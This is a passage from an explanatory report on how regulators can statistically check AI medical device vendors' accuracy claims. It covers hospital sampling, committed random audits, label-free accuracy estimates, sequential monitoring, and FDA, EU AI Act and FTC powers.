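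| Hospitals drawn at random | Standard error with 162 cases in total | With 10,000 cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 points | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| All 20 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Spreading 162 cases over all 20 hospitals, about eight in each, gives nearly as good an estimate as 10,000 cases from four hospitals.

If the regulator has plenty of cases in each hospital, only the number of hospitals, H, matters. To estimate the average to within 2 points with 95% confidence, it needs 1.96 × 6/√H to be at most 2, which takes 35 hospitals if a very large number use the product. If only 20 hospitals use it, 13 are enough, because only seven are left that could change the average.

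A regulator needs fewer hospitals to cast doubt on an inflated claim. With four hospitals drawn at random and many patients in each, the standard error is about 2.8 points. The vendor's claimed 87.3% is more than two and a half standard errors above the true 80%, so a test with a 5% error rate would reject it about 84% of the time if the regulator knows the spread across hospitals. If the regulator has to estimate the spread from the same four results, the test would reject the claim about 65% of the time. Among FDA summaries that report the number of test sites, the median is also four, so the regulator would need no more sites than many vendors already use. But it would have to choose the hospitals at random, and refusals to take part could reintroduce selection bias.

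### An audit drawn from live use

People and products can treat a recognizable test differently from ordinary work, so its results may be unrepresentative. Besides a penalty for misdescribing customers, which depends on data from real use, deVadoss proposes an audit that avoids this problem.

Suppose the 20 hospitals will use the product on 20,000 patients over the next few months. The auditor picks 400 of these future cases at random, for example the 17th and the 52nd to arrive. Before the first patient arrives, the auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a coded version of the list that nobody can read and the auditor can't change later. The hospitals then use the product as usual. Afterwards, independent experts establish the correct diagnosis in the 400 cases, and the auditor reveals the list so that anyone can check it against the code.

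The result is unbiased because nothing about a case depends on whether it is on the list. An audited case is therefore as likely to go wrong as any other. Each hospital supplies cases in proportion to its use, so the sample follows the deployment mix even if nobody knows what that mix is. The commitment also stops the auditor from dropping awkward cases after seeing how they turned out.

deVadoss gives an example in which a product should fail in less than 5% of cases. It passes if it fails in no more than 11 of 400. A product that fails exactly 5% of the time then has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, while one that fails 2% of the time passes about nine times in ten.

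Selecting cases at random doesn't prevent biased judging. If the vendor's staff judged the cases and excused a third of the errors as reasonable differences of opinion, measured accuracy would rise from 80% to 86.7%. deVadoss lists this as an attack on the audit that can't be addressed statistically, so the judges have to be independent of the vendor. They should also reach their diagnosis without seeing the product's answer. Hospital records may not be enough, because a doctor who followed the product's advice may have recorded its mistake as the diagnosis.

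### The price of a guarantee for a small group

An audit of 400 random cases can easily miss a serious problem in a small group of patients. Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate, and the product fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases and 2% of the time for everyone else. The overall failure rate is then 2.13%, and deVadoss calculates that the product would pass the audit 85% of the time. With 1,600 cases it would pass almost every time, because a larger audit measures the overall rate more precisely, and that rate is below the limit.

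The 400 cases include about four patients from the group, far too few to judge how well the product works for them. deVadoss calculates that an acceptable product needs 312 cases from the group to have an 80% chance of passing the same test for that group alone. A random audit would need 31,200 cases to include that many. In general, if a group makes up a share m of all cases, a random audit must be 1/m times as large as the sample needed from the group.

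An auditor who can recognise the group in advance, perhaps by age, needs to judge only the 312 relevant cases. But the product still has to treat about 31,200 patients before 312 members of the group have appeared, so a new product may be in use for a long time before anyone can give such a guarantee.

Each of the 20 hospitals supplies 5% of the cases, so repeating the 162-case check in every hospital takes 20 times as many cases, or 3,240.

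### When one sample can serve many hospitals

A regulator might hope to get by with fewer cases by using one hospital's patients to estimate a model's accuracy at another. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a study from Purdue University and the University of Arizona, worked out when this is possible. For a fixed model and m environments, such as hospitals, they asked how many cases are needed to estimate the model's accuracy in every environment to within ε, with probability at most δ that any of the estimates is off by more than that.

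If the environments have nothing in common, the number of cases grows in proportion to m/ε², so there is no real saving over testing each one separately. Finding only the accuracy in the worst environment is no cheaper, because the worst could be any of them. If the environments overlap, a number of cases proportional to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough. V measures how well a single shared pool of cases can cover all the environments. To calculate it, let pᵢ(z) be the share of cases of type z in environment i, and q(z) the share in the shared pool. The mismatch between them is

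Σ pᵢ(z)²/q(z) − 1

where the sum runs over all types of case. V is the mismatch for the worst-covered environment when the evaluator has chosen the best possible pool. For 20 hospitals, V is 0 if they all have the same mix of cases and 19 if no type of case appears in more than one hospital.

For example, suppose 70% of patients are young and 30% elderly in ten hospitals, and the reverse is true in the other ten. A pool with equal numbers of each gives a mismatch of 0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5 − 1 = 0.16, so 1 + V is only 1.16. The evaluator tests the model on the pool and then, for each hospital, weights the cases by how common their age group is there. With δ at 5%, going from one hospital to 20 also doubles the logarithm, so the formula implies that testing for all 20 takes about 2.3 times as many cases as testing for one.

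The saving depends on young patients in different hospitals being the same type of case. Wu and colleagues define a case by both the input and the correct answer, and they assume that the evaluator knows how common every case is in every environment. If each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark on the images, hardly any image from one hospital could have come from another, and V will be close to 19. The regulator then has to go back to testing each hospital separately, unless it has good reason to believe that the marks don't affect the product.

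Wu and colleagues also show that no practical test can verify some claims. Suppose a vendor claims that its product, which takes 40 yes-or-no inputs, never makes a mistake. Those inputs allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the product could be right on all of them except 2,001 in a row. Even with 100 million tests, an evaluator who can't look inside the product would probably miss that block and couldn't reliably tell the product from a perfect one. Such rare failures hardly affect average accuracy, so this result doesn't prevent a regulator from checking a claim of 87% accuracy. But a regulator should not accept test results as proof that a product never fails.

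### Estimating accuracy without labels

Confirmed diagnoses are expensive, and some arrive only months later. But every hospital steadily produces unlabelled cases, meaning inputs and the product's answers to them. If these were enough to estimate accuracy, a regulator could check all 15 hospitals that the vendor left out.

The simplest approach is to reweight the old test results. If elderly patients are twice as common in a new hospital as they were in the tests, each elderly patient's test result counts twice as much. This works if the product is as accurate for elderly patients in the new hospital as it was for those in the tests.

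*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses a model's confidence in its own answers to estimate its accuracy. Suppose the model is right 87% of the time in the labelled tests. ATC finds the confidence level that 13% of those test cases fall below, say 0.7. If 20% of the cases in a new hospital fall below 0.7, ATC estimates the model's accuracy there at 80%.

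On most of the image and text datasets that Garg and colleagues tried, the estimates were off by less than 6 points on average, and often by much less. They were worse when the new data contained kinds of object missing from the training data, such as new breeds of a familiar kind of animal. In those cases, the better version of ATC was off by 7 to 18 points on average, which could be enough to hide the difference between 87% and 80%.

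*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that compares several models with one another. It builds on the finding that when models' accuracy on unfamiliar data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often follow a straight line. Drawing that line requires labels for the unfamiliar data, but counting how often two models give the same answer does not. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same one.

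In the hospital example, the vendor's 20 versions make 190 pairs. The regulator measures how often each pair agrees in the test hospitals and in a new hospital, and fits a line

z(agreement in new hospital) = a × z(agreement in test hospitals) + b

where z is again a percentage's position on a bell curve. If a is 1 and b is −0.28, the same line turns an accuracy of 87% in the test hospitals into 80% in the new one.

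A regulator can tell that this method's estimate is unreliable if the agreement rates don't follow a line. On satellite images, the line explained more than 99% of the variation in agreement, and the estimates were off by 1.3 points on average. On the tumour images from a new hospital, the line explained only 23%, and the average error was 5.5 points. ATC's error on those tumour images was 11.9 points, and ATC has no comparable check.

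A good line does not guarantee a correct estimate. If all 20 versions had learned to detect a collapsed lung by looking for a chest tube, they would agree perfectly on untreated patients and miss every collapsed lung. The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks. For random forests and other kinds of model that Baek and colleagues tried, the agreement line had a different slope or position from the accuracy line.

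### The Suitability Filter

A regulator often has to decide only whether a product is good enough in a new hospital, and it wants to know how often that decision will be wrong. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, designed a test for this purpose. In the hospital example, it would work as follows:

1. The vendor sets aside two labelled samples from its test hospitals, a training sample and a reference sample. The product itself must not have been trained on either.
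2. For every case, the filter calculates 12 signals from the product's output. They include the highest probability it gives to any diagnosis, the gap between its two leading diagnoses, and how evenly it spreads its probabilities.
3. A logistic regression, fitted to the training sample, converts the signals into an estimated probability that the product is right about that case.
4. The new hospital supplies unlabelled cases. The average of their estimated probabilities, u, is the estimated accuracy in that hospital. The average for the reference sample, r, is the estimated accuracy in the tests.
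5. The regulator chooses a margin, m, which is the largest drop in accuracy it will accept. The filter starts from the assumption that the drop is larger than m and gives the verdict "suitable" only if the data make that assumption implausible. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive".

The last step uses the statistic

t = (u + m − r) / √(sᵤ²/nᵤ + sᵣ²/nᵣ)

where sᵤ and sᵣ are the standard deviations of the estimated probabilities, and nᵤ and nᵣ are the numbers of cases. At a 5% error rate with large samples, the verdict is "suitable" if t is above about 1.645.

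Suppose r is 87%, u is 86%, the margin is 3 points and both standard deviations are 20 points. With 1,000 cases in each sample, t is about 2.2 and the verdict is "suitable". With 200 in each, t is 1.0 and the verdict is "inconclusive", although the estimates are the same. The test has no "unsuitable" verdict, so a hospital that gets "inconclusive" can't tell whether the product is doing badly or the sample was too small.

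Pouget and colleagues ran almost 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions. The model's accuracy ranged from 68% on European images from 2014 to 34% on later images from Africa. With a margin of zero, the filter never classified the model as suitable in the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy was more than 3 points lower than in the reference sample. It made some mistakes when the fall was smaller. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher than in the reference sample, it correctly classified the model as suitable more than 80% of the time.

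These are good results, but the accuracy estimates behind the verdicts were less reliable. In new environments, the filter often overestimated accuracy, and the error tended to grow as the model got worse. The verdicts were still mostly right because accuracy fell faster than the error grew. A regulator that allowed a margin of several points would have less protection, because the overestimate could hide a drop larger than the margin.

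Pouget and colleagues suggest correcting the margin with a small labelled sample from the new hospital. If the filter estimates accuracy there at 85% when the true figure is 80%, and estimates the reference sample correctly, a margin of 3 points becomes 3 − 5 = −2. The product would then need an estimated accuracy 2 points above the reference to count as suitable. The correction makes sense, but it requires the confirmed diagnoses that the filter was meant to replace.

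The filter also assumes that the vendor and the hospital both behave honestly and supply representative data, which a regulator checking a vendor's claim can't take for granted. All 12 signals come from the product's own output, so a vendor could make the product look more accurate by having it report higher confidence on unfamiliar cases.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Pouget and colleagues designed their filter for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most label-free methods assume the right answers stay the same. This assumption can fail without any sign in the unlabelled data.

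For example, suppose half of the patients in the test hospitals have a disease. A shadow appears on the scans of 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The product diagnoses the disease whenever it finds a shadow, so its accuracy is (90% + 70%)/2 = 80%. In a new hospital, only 36% of scans show a shadow, compared with 60% in the tests. This drop has at least two possible explanations.

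| | A shadow means what it did in the tests | The disease is rarer, but looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow | 36% | 36% |
| Patients who have the disease | 35% | 10% |
| Patients with a shadow who have the disease | 75% | 25% |
| The product's accuracy | 83% | 72% |

The scans, the product's answers and its confidence are the same in both columns. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 5.5 points in one of them. Reweighting the old results gives 83%, which is correct only if the first explanation is correct.

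Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the model, unlabelled data determine its accuracy only if we assume enough about the change to determine the right answers too. A better algorithm can't remove the need for these assumptions, because the missing information isn't in the data.

In the example, even a rough outside count of how many patients turned out to have the disease would show which explanation was right. Label-free estimates also help the regulator decide where to collect labels. If the estimate for one hospital is 10 points below the others, the regulator has a good reason to collect labels there first. If all the estimates are high, the regulator still needs a random labelled sample.

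### Checking every month

Patients, equipment and the product itself can change after an audit, so the regulator may want to repeat it. Suppose it tests a fresh sample every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Even if the product's accuracy is exactly as claimed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

If a regulator checks the vendor's claim every month with a test that has a 5% false alarm rate, and the monthly results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within three years is 84%. A regulator that tested each of 20 hospitals separately every month would expect 12 false alarms a year.

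*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A regulator therefore can't rely on them if it adds new cases to one growing sample and recalculates the result each month until it looks alarming. Each recalculation is another chance to be misled by an unlucky run.

A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the regulator looks. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets, an approach that *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies to AI systems in use. The regulator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each case that the vendor's claim is too high. To test 87% against 80%, it multiplies its money by 0.20/0.13 = 1.54 after each wrong diagnosis and by 0.80/0.87 = 0.92 after each right one.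 If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

0.13 × 1.54 + 0.87 × 0.92 = 1

so the regulator can't expect to make a profit. Its total is the same kind of running measure of evidence as the one behind the staged licences. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, so the regulator raises the alarm if it does.

If the true accuracy is 80%, the total reaches $20 after about 165 cases on average, close to the 162 that the one-off test needed, although any single run may take many more or fewer. But if the true accuracy is 84%, the total tends to shrink slightly with each case, so it may never reach $20 even though the claim is false. Practical methods avoid this by spreading the money over many bets or by adjusting the bets as results come in. The cases must still come from all the hospitals at random, because betting on one hospital's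 patients tests only that hospital.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents sequential methods that ignore harmless changes. A new scanner may change every image without affecting accuracy, so an alarm triggered by the change in images would waste time. The methods calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate in the original tests and a cautious lower limit on the average error rate since the product went into use. They raise an alarm only if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

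An alarm based on average accuracy over the whole period is slow to detect a decline. If a product were 87% accurate for a year and then fell to 77%, its average would still be 82% after another year.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled cases

The regulator can raise the alarm slightly sooner by also using unlabelled cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the missing labels and a small labelled sample to correct the resulting error estimate. Suppose the second model's labels imply that the product is wrong in 15% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. In 100 labelled cases, the second model's labels also imply an error rate of 15%, but the true rate is 20%. The regulator adds the 5-point difference to the 15% from the unlabelled cases and estimates the product's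 error rate at 20%.

The correction works even if the second model is poor, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same source. A better second model makes the estimate more precise. The correction also avoids the problem in the shadow example, because the labelled cases would show that the meaning of a shadow had changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on images that became gradually noisier, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method, which combined both kinds of image, raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the method that used only the labelled images. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a second experiment, with a language model answering questions, the combined method saved about 30 steps out of 250. These gains are modest.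 The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a regulator that insisted on 5% would have to wait longer.

### What hospitals monitor now

Much of the monitoring hospitals can do today doesn't measure accuracy. *State of the AI* describes a radiology programme that checks its AI tools every day for technical failures, and every week for changes in the tools' input data and in how often doctors use them. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a trial that tracked how often several vendors' chest X-ray products found each condition, adjusted for patients' age and sex. A sudden rise in findings might mean that a product had started to report disease where there was none, or that more patients were ill.

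In that trial, the monitoring platform kept its raw data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one site's data after that period, so they could report these results only for the other site. A regulator that wants to audit past cases needs hospitals to keep the inputs, the product's answers and its version number for at least as long as it takes to confirm the diagnoses.

An alarm is a reason to investigate before deciding what to do. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that the hospital look for the cause with the developer, doctors, IT staff and statisticians, since the problem may be how the hospital collects its data. Withdrawing the product also has a drawback, because someone else has to do its work. deVadoss simulated a system whose failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through a run of 2,000 cases. A sequential alarm sounded an average of 55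 cases after the jump, and a backup that failed 1% of the time took over. Failures fell from about 220 to 41 per run. Because the backup's failure rate was 19 percentage points lower, switching to it was worthwhile only if it cost less per case than 19% of the harm done by one failure.

When the failure rate rose only to 8%, the alarm sounded in 45% of the runs, after an average of 490 cases. The other runs ended before there was enough evidence to trigger it.

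### Applying for a certificate again and again

A bad product may also eventually pass by luck if a regulator withdraws its certificate but lets the vendor reapply as often as it likes. deVadoss simulated series of 24 applications in which 30% of the products submitted failed exactly 5% of the time and so just missed the standard. When every application faced the same test, with at most a 5% chance of passing a bad product, at least one bad product passed in 23% of the simulations.

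Halving the permitted error rate after each application reduced this to 1%, but good products then passed only 21% of the time because the later tests were almost impossible to pass. A compromise called α-investing makes the next test easier after a pass and harder after a failure. Under this method, good products passed 92% of the time. At least one bad product got through in 34% of the simulations, but bad products made up less than 3% of all those certified. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to avoid certifying even one bad product or to keep the share of bad ones low.

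## What powers do regulators have now, and what evidence do they receive?

US and EU regulators can obtain much more evidence about a vendor's tests than the vendor publishes. But much of what the FDA asks for is recommended, not required, and the EU AI Act's main duties for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

### What the FDA can require

Most AI medical devices enter the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device need not contain any AI. The FDA decides whether the new device is about as safe and effective as the old one, and it can do that without estimating the new device's average accuracy in the hospitals that buy it.

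The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes a system designed to evaluate a device at one point in time, on the assumption that the device will stay largely the same. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to file again.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Ordinary diagnostic errors may not meet the criteria for reporting, so a product could be 80% accurate for years, instead of the claimed 87%, and generate few reports. For some devices, including those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health, the FDA can also order the manufacturer to study performance after sale.

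### Several sites, and not the training sites

The FDA says in its final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), that test data should generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended but not required.

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), usually called the lifecycle guidance, describes a single test site as generally inadequate. It gives at least three geographically diverse US sites, or health systems, as an example of what may be appropriate.

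A vendor could follow that example and still choose favourable hospitals. If it tested in all 20 hospitals and filed only its best three results, it would report 88.8% on average for a product that is right 80% of the time. Requiring hospitals from three different regions would limit the choice, but every region probably has a hospital with new scanners. Even three hospitals picked at random would typically give an average that is off by about 3.3 points.

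The draft would give FDA reviewers other ways to check the figure. Under it, the manufacturer should name every site, account for every patient enrolled, set its pass marks beforehand, and break down the results by site and equipment brand. It should also explain how it kept the test data from the model's developers, and list any differences between the version it tested and the version it will sell. The FDA wants this list so it can tell whether anyone adjusted the model after seeing the test results.

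Data from separate sites may still share a misleading cue. The FDA gives the example of a ruler in photographs of melanoma, and dermatologists in many hospitals may include one when they photograph suspicious moles.

For products that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares how well doctors do with and without the product. The vendor can also choose which doctors take part. If the product helps junior doctors more than specialists, a study with mostly junior doctors will make it look more useful than it would be in a specialist centre.

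### Tests that the vendor commits to in advance

In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again.

The FDA describes hypothetical software that warns of a sudden decline in intensive-care patients. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still catching nearly as many real emergencies. If the retrained version meets the targets in the plan, the manufacturer can release it. But if the new version also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer can't claim this without a new submission, because the plan didn't say how to test those predictions.

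Although the guidance is only a recommendation, an authorised plan has legal force. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. The plan therefore partly serves as a register of tests for planned updates. The FDA also suggests that the plan describe how the manufacturer will stop its developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

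The manufacturer chooses whether to submit a plan, which covers only updates. The manufacturer also proposes the test sites. A change that fails its test must stay out of the product, but the manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

### Which FDA documents are final

| Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Change control plans | Final |
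| Lifecycle guidance, including the advice on three sites | Draft since January 2025 |
| Generative AI devices | Discussion paper, with no regulatory force |

The current edition of the first document is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August.

The FDA has been slow to finalise the lifecycle guidance. In its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency put it on the "B-list" of documents it will publish if resources permit. MedTech Dive reported that in April 2026 the head of the agency's device centre said a final version was planned. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it had become a top priority for the next 12 months. Until the guidance is final, a manufacturer that tests at one site is ignoring advice that the FDA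 has not formally adopted.

In September 2025 the FDA also asked for comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI medical devices, including which data to use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*.

The August 2026 discussion paper contains bolder ideas, though only for generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a two-stage evaluation. The product would first undergo standard, reusable tests. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in a more realistic setting, such as with real patients' data or in a shadow deployment, where the product runs alongside normal care without affecting it. If someone other than the vendor wrote the standard tests, the vendor would have much less freedom to choose easy ones, but it could still tune its product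 to them because they would be reusable.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out the paper's ideas. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### What the public can see

Public summaries contain much less than the draft guidance asks for. Only 18.4% of the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues reviewed gave the number of test sites. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 devices and found that the summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% and stated that there had been none for another 24%.

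These reviews measure what manufacturers disclose, which may be less than they tested. A manufacturer can tell the FDA which hospitals it tested in and leave them out of the public summary, so the agency may have seen the names even when the summary omits them. Without that information, a hospital comparing two products can't tell whether one vendor tested in a single clinic and the other in ten.

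The agency could fix part of this problem by adding a few lines to each summary that give the number of sites, the lowest and highest results, and the manufacturer's reason for choosing those sites.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will give regulators broader access to a vendor's tests, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Under the Act as adopted, a medical device belongs to the second group if it needs an outside assessment before sale. EU law on medical devices applies to it in the meantime.

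These are the provisions of the 2024 text that matter most for a reported accuracy figure:

| Provision | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| Article 9 | The provider tests the system before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance |
| Article 10 | Test data are sufficiently representative and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use |
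| Article 11 and Annex IV | The provider keeps test logs and dated, signed test reports |
| Articles 13 and 15 | The instructions for use state the system's accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it |
| Article 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life |
| Article 74 | Authorities get full access to documents and to training and test data, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient |

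Article 10 comes closest to requiring that the reported set match the deployment mix. A vendor that sells to hospitals across Europe would have to explain why five of those hospitals represent the rest. However, the Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative" and requires it only as far as the product's purpose demands. Mukundan and colleagues note that the article also covers assumptions about what the data measure. That could matter for a label like "infiltration" on chest X-rays, which different hospitals seem to apply to different pictures.

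Articles 13 and 15 would require vendors to give every customer an accuracy figure. A vendor could comply by reporting a single average, which would hide a weak result in one type of hospital unless the vendor knew about that result and had to disclose it.

If a vendor tested in 20 hospitals and published five results, an inspector with access to the test logs could find the other 15, provided the vendor logged them. An informal trial before the official tests might leave no record.

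Medical devices above the lowest risk class usually need approval from a notified body, an organisation that EU governments authorise to assess products. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the vendor's tests, the Act requires it to carry out adequate tests itself. That power is the strongest one here for countering a vendor's choice of hospitals, because the notified body could pick different ones. But manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, which gives those bodies a reason not to be too demanding.

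The vendor may rely on data from its customers for monitoring. If only the best-equipped hospitals send data back, the monitoring will repeat the bias of the original tests. The data would also have to include confirmed diagnoses.

### Evidence behind an advertisement

US consumer-protection law instead applies to what a company says about its product. Under a 1984 FTC policy, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Finding good evidence later does not undo the violation.

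If an advertisement mentions a certain level of proof, such as "tests show 87% accuracy", the company must have at least that level of proof. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence the company needs by weighing the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would consider reasonable.

Suppose the hospital vendor advertises "87% accuracy in hospitals". The FTC would first ask how the intended audience would reasonably understand this. Most buyers would probably take it to include hospitals like their own, and few statisticians would accept five hand-picked hospitals as evidence for that claim. The vendor's evidence would support the claim if it instead advertised "87% accuracy in these five hospitals" and named them. The duty therefore gives vendors a reason to narrow their claims,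 which would help buyers even without further testing.

The FTC can demand the evidence during an investigation, but it doesn't review advertisements beforehand. It acted against Workado only after the company had advertised its detector. The agency has less basis for acting against a vendor that makes no public accuracy claim and lets buyers draw their own conclusions from a list of famous customers.

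### Disclosure to hospitals

Another US rule covers predictive tools in patient-record software. The federal office that certifies this software finalized the rule in 2024. From January 2025, developers had to give hospital users facts about each tool they supply, including whether anyone had tested it on data from another source, who did so, in what setting and with what results.

The rule required developers to disclose any external validation but did not require them to carry it out, and a developer could state that no such information was available. It required disclosure to users, not to the general public, so it would not have given outside researchers access to Epic's internal documents.

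In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital should check the current rule before counting on receiving this information. Either way, it can make disclosure a condition of its contract.

### The Validity Case

The rules above mostly concern tests, documents and advertisements. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to start instead from the claim someone will rely on to make an important decision about people. They propose a "Validity Case", a document that states the claim, the evidence and assumptions behind it, why these apply to the people and setting in question, and what should happen if they turn out to be wrong.

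An assessor who examines the case can reach four findings:

| Finding | Response | How it might arise in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it | The vendor claims "87% accuracy" without naming any patients or setting |
| The evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim | The vendor offers five hospitals as evidence for 20 and doesn't say how it chose them |
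| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it | The results are sound for the five hospitals tested |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the affected use and review past decisions | A random audit of all 20 hospitals finds 80% accuracy |

The vendor would supply evidence of what the product can do in general, and each hospital would have to justify using it locally. This division is sensible because a vendor may not know how a hospital's scanners or routines differ from those in the tests. But a small hospital with no statistician could find it very hard to provide that justification.

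Mukundan and colleagues also suggest that regulators with uncertain evidence ask whether the same action would be justified under every credible possibility. Suppose the regulator knows that the vendor published its best five results and that accuracy has a standard deviation of at most 6 points across the 20 hospitals. Average accuracy is then between 76.9% and 85.2%. The regulator can approve the product without narrowing that range if it is worth using at 75%, but needs more data if it is worth using only above 80%.

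Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases improve decisions, and they warn that a completed template is not assurance by itself. They reject any universal accuracy threshold, so two assessors could reach different findings from the same evidence. They want researchers to study, among other questions, whether assessors would be consistent.

### Would better tests cost too much?

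Testing in more hospitals is expensive because each hospital needs a contract, an ethics review and someone to extract the data. Vendors can object to this expense, but the objection is weaker if they already plan a large test, because they can spread the same number of patients, or fewer, across more hospitals.

Suppose each hospital costs $50,000 to set up and each case costs $200, mostly to have experts confirm the diagnosis. The standard errors below assume a lottery picks the hospitals.

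| Test | Cases | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hospitals, 200 patients in each | 1,000 | $450,000 | 2.7 points |
| 5 hospitals, 2,000 patients in each | 10,000 | $2,250,000 | 2.4 points |
| 20 hospitals, 50 patients in each | 1,000 | $1,200,000 | 1.3 points |

The test in all 20 hospitals costs about half as much as the large test in five and is nearly twice as precise. But a start-up that could afford only the first test would need another $750,000, so the objection is serious for that company. A regulator could let it sell first to the kinds of hospital where it has run tests, or several vendors could share the cost of a network of test hospitals.

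### Trade secrets

US and EU law both require officials to protect confidential business information, which weakens the argument vendors may make that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. Regulators also already handle far more sensitive material than a list of hospitals. The FDA's draft, for example, asks for a description of the model detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one.

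If a vendor publishes a list of its test hospitals, competitors might learn who its partners are. The vendor could instead give the names only to the regulator and publish each result with the hospital's size, region and type of scanner.

The argument for keeping the test data themselves secret is stronger. Patients have a right to privacy. A vendor's developers can also tune the model to test cases they have seen, which is a reason to hide the cases from the vendor as well as from its rivals.

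### Delay to useful products

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated regulatory framework could keep helpful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers, accepts that the framework could be too lax as well as too strict, and it supports stricter requirements for devices that act independently or could do serious harm.

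A regulator can't tell whether delaying the product would help or harm patients without knowing its accuracy, which is the figure in dispute. Suppose that doctors diagnose 83% of patients correctly without the product, that they would always follow its answer if they had it, and that the 20 hospitals see 20,000 patients a month. Each month of delay would then mean 800 fewer correct diagnoses if the product is 87% accurate, but 600 more if it is 80% accurate.

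A shadow deployment could often settle this without exposing patients to the product's mistakes. The hospitals would see more than the 162 or so patients needed to tell 87% from 80% in a day, though confirming the diagnoses could take much longer.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would get good products to patients sooner, but it would work only if the agency received the monitoring data and could act on them. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The agency may also need new legal powers to impose the new controls after sale.

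### Which power exposes which part of the gap

Each power can expose at least one of the four parts of the gap between the reported figure and average accuracy in use.

| Power | Status in early December 2026 | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| FDA asks for patient numbers and reasons for the sample size | Draft recommendation | Chance error |
| FDA asks for named test sites, separate from the training sites, with results for each | Draft recommendation | Environment selection, if reviewers compare the sites with likely customers |
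| FDA asks how the manufacturer protected the test data and whether it changed the model after the test | Draft recommendation | Model selection |
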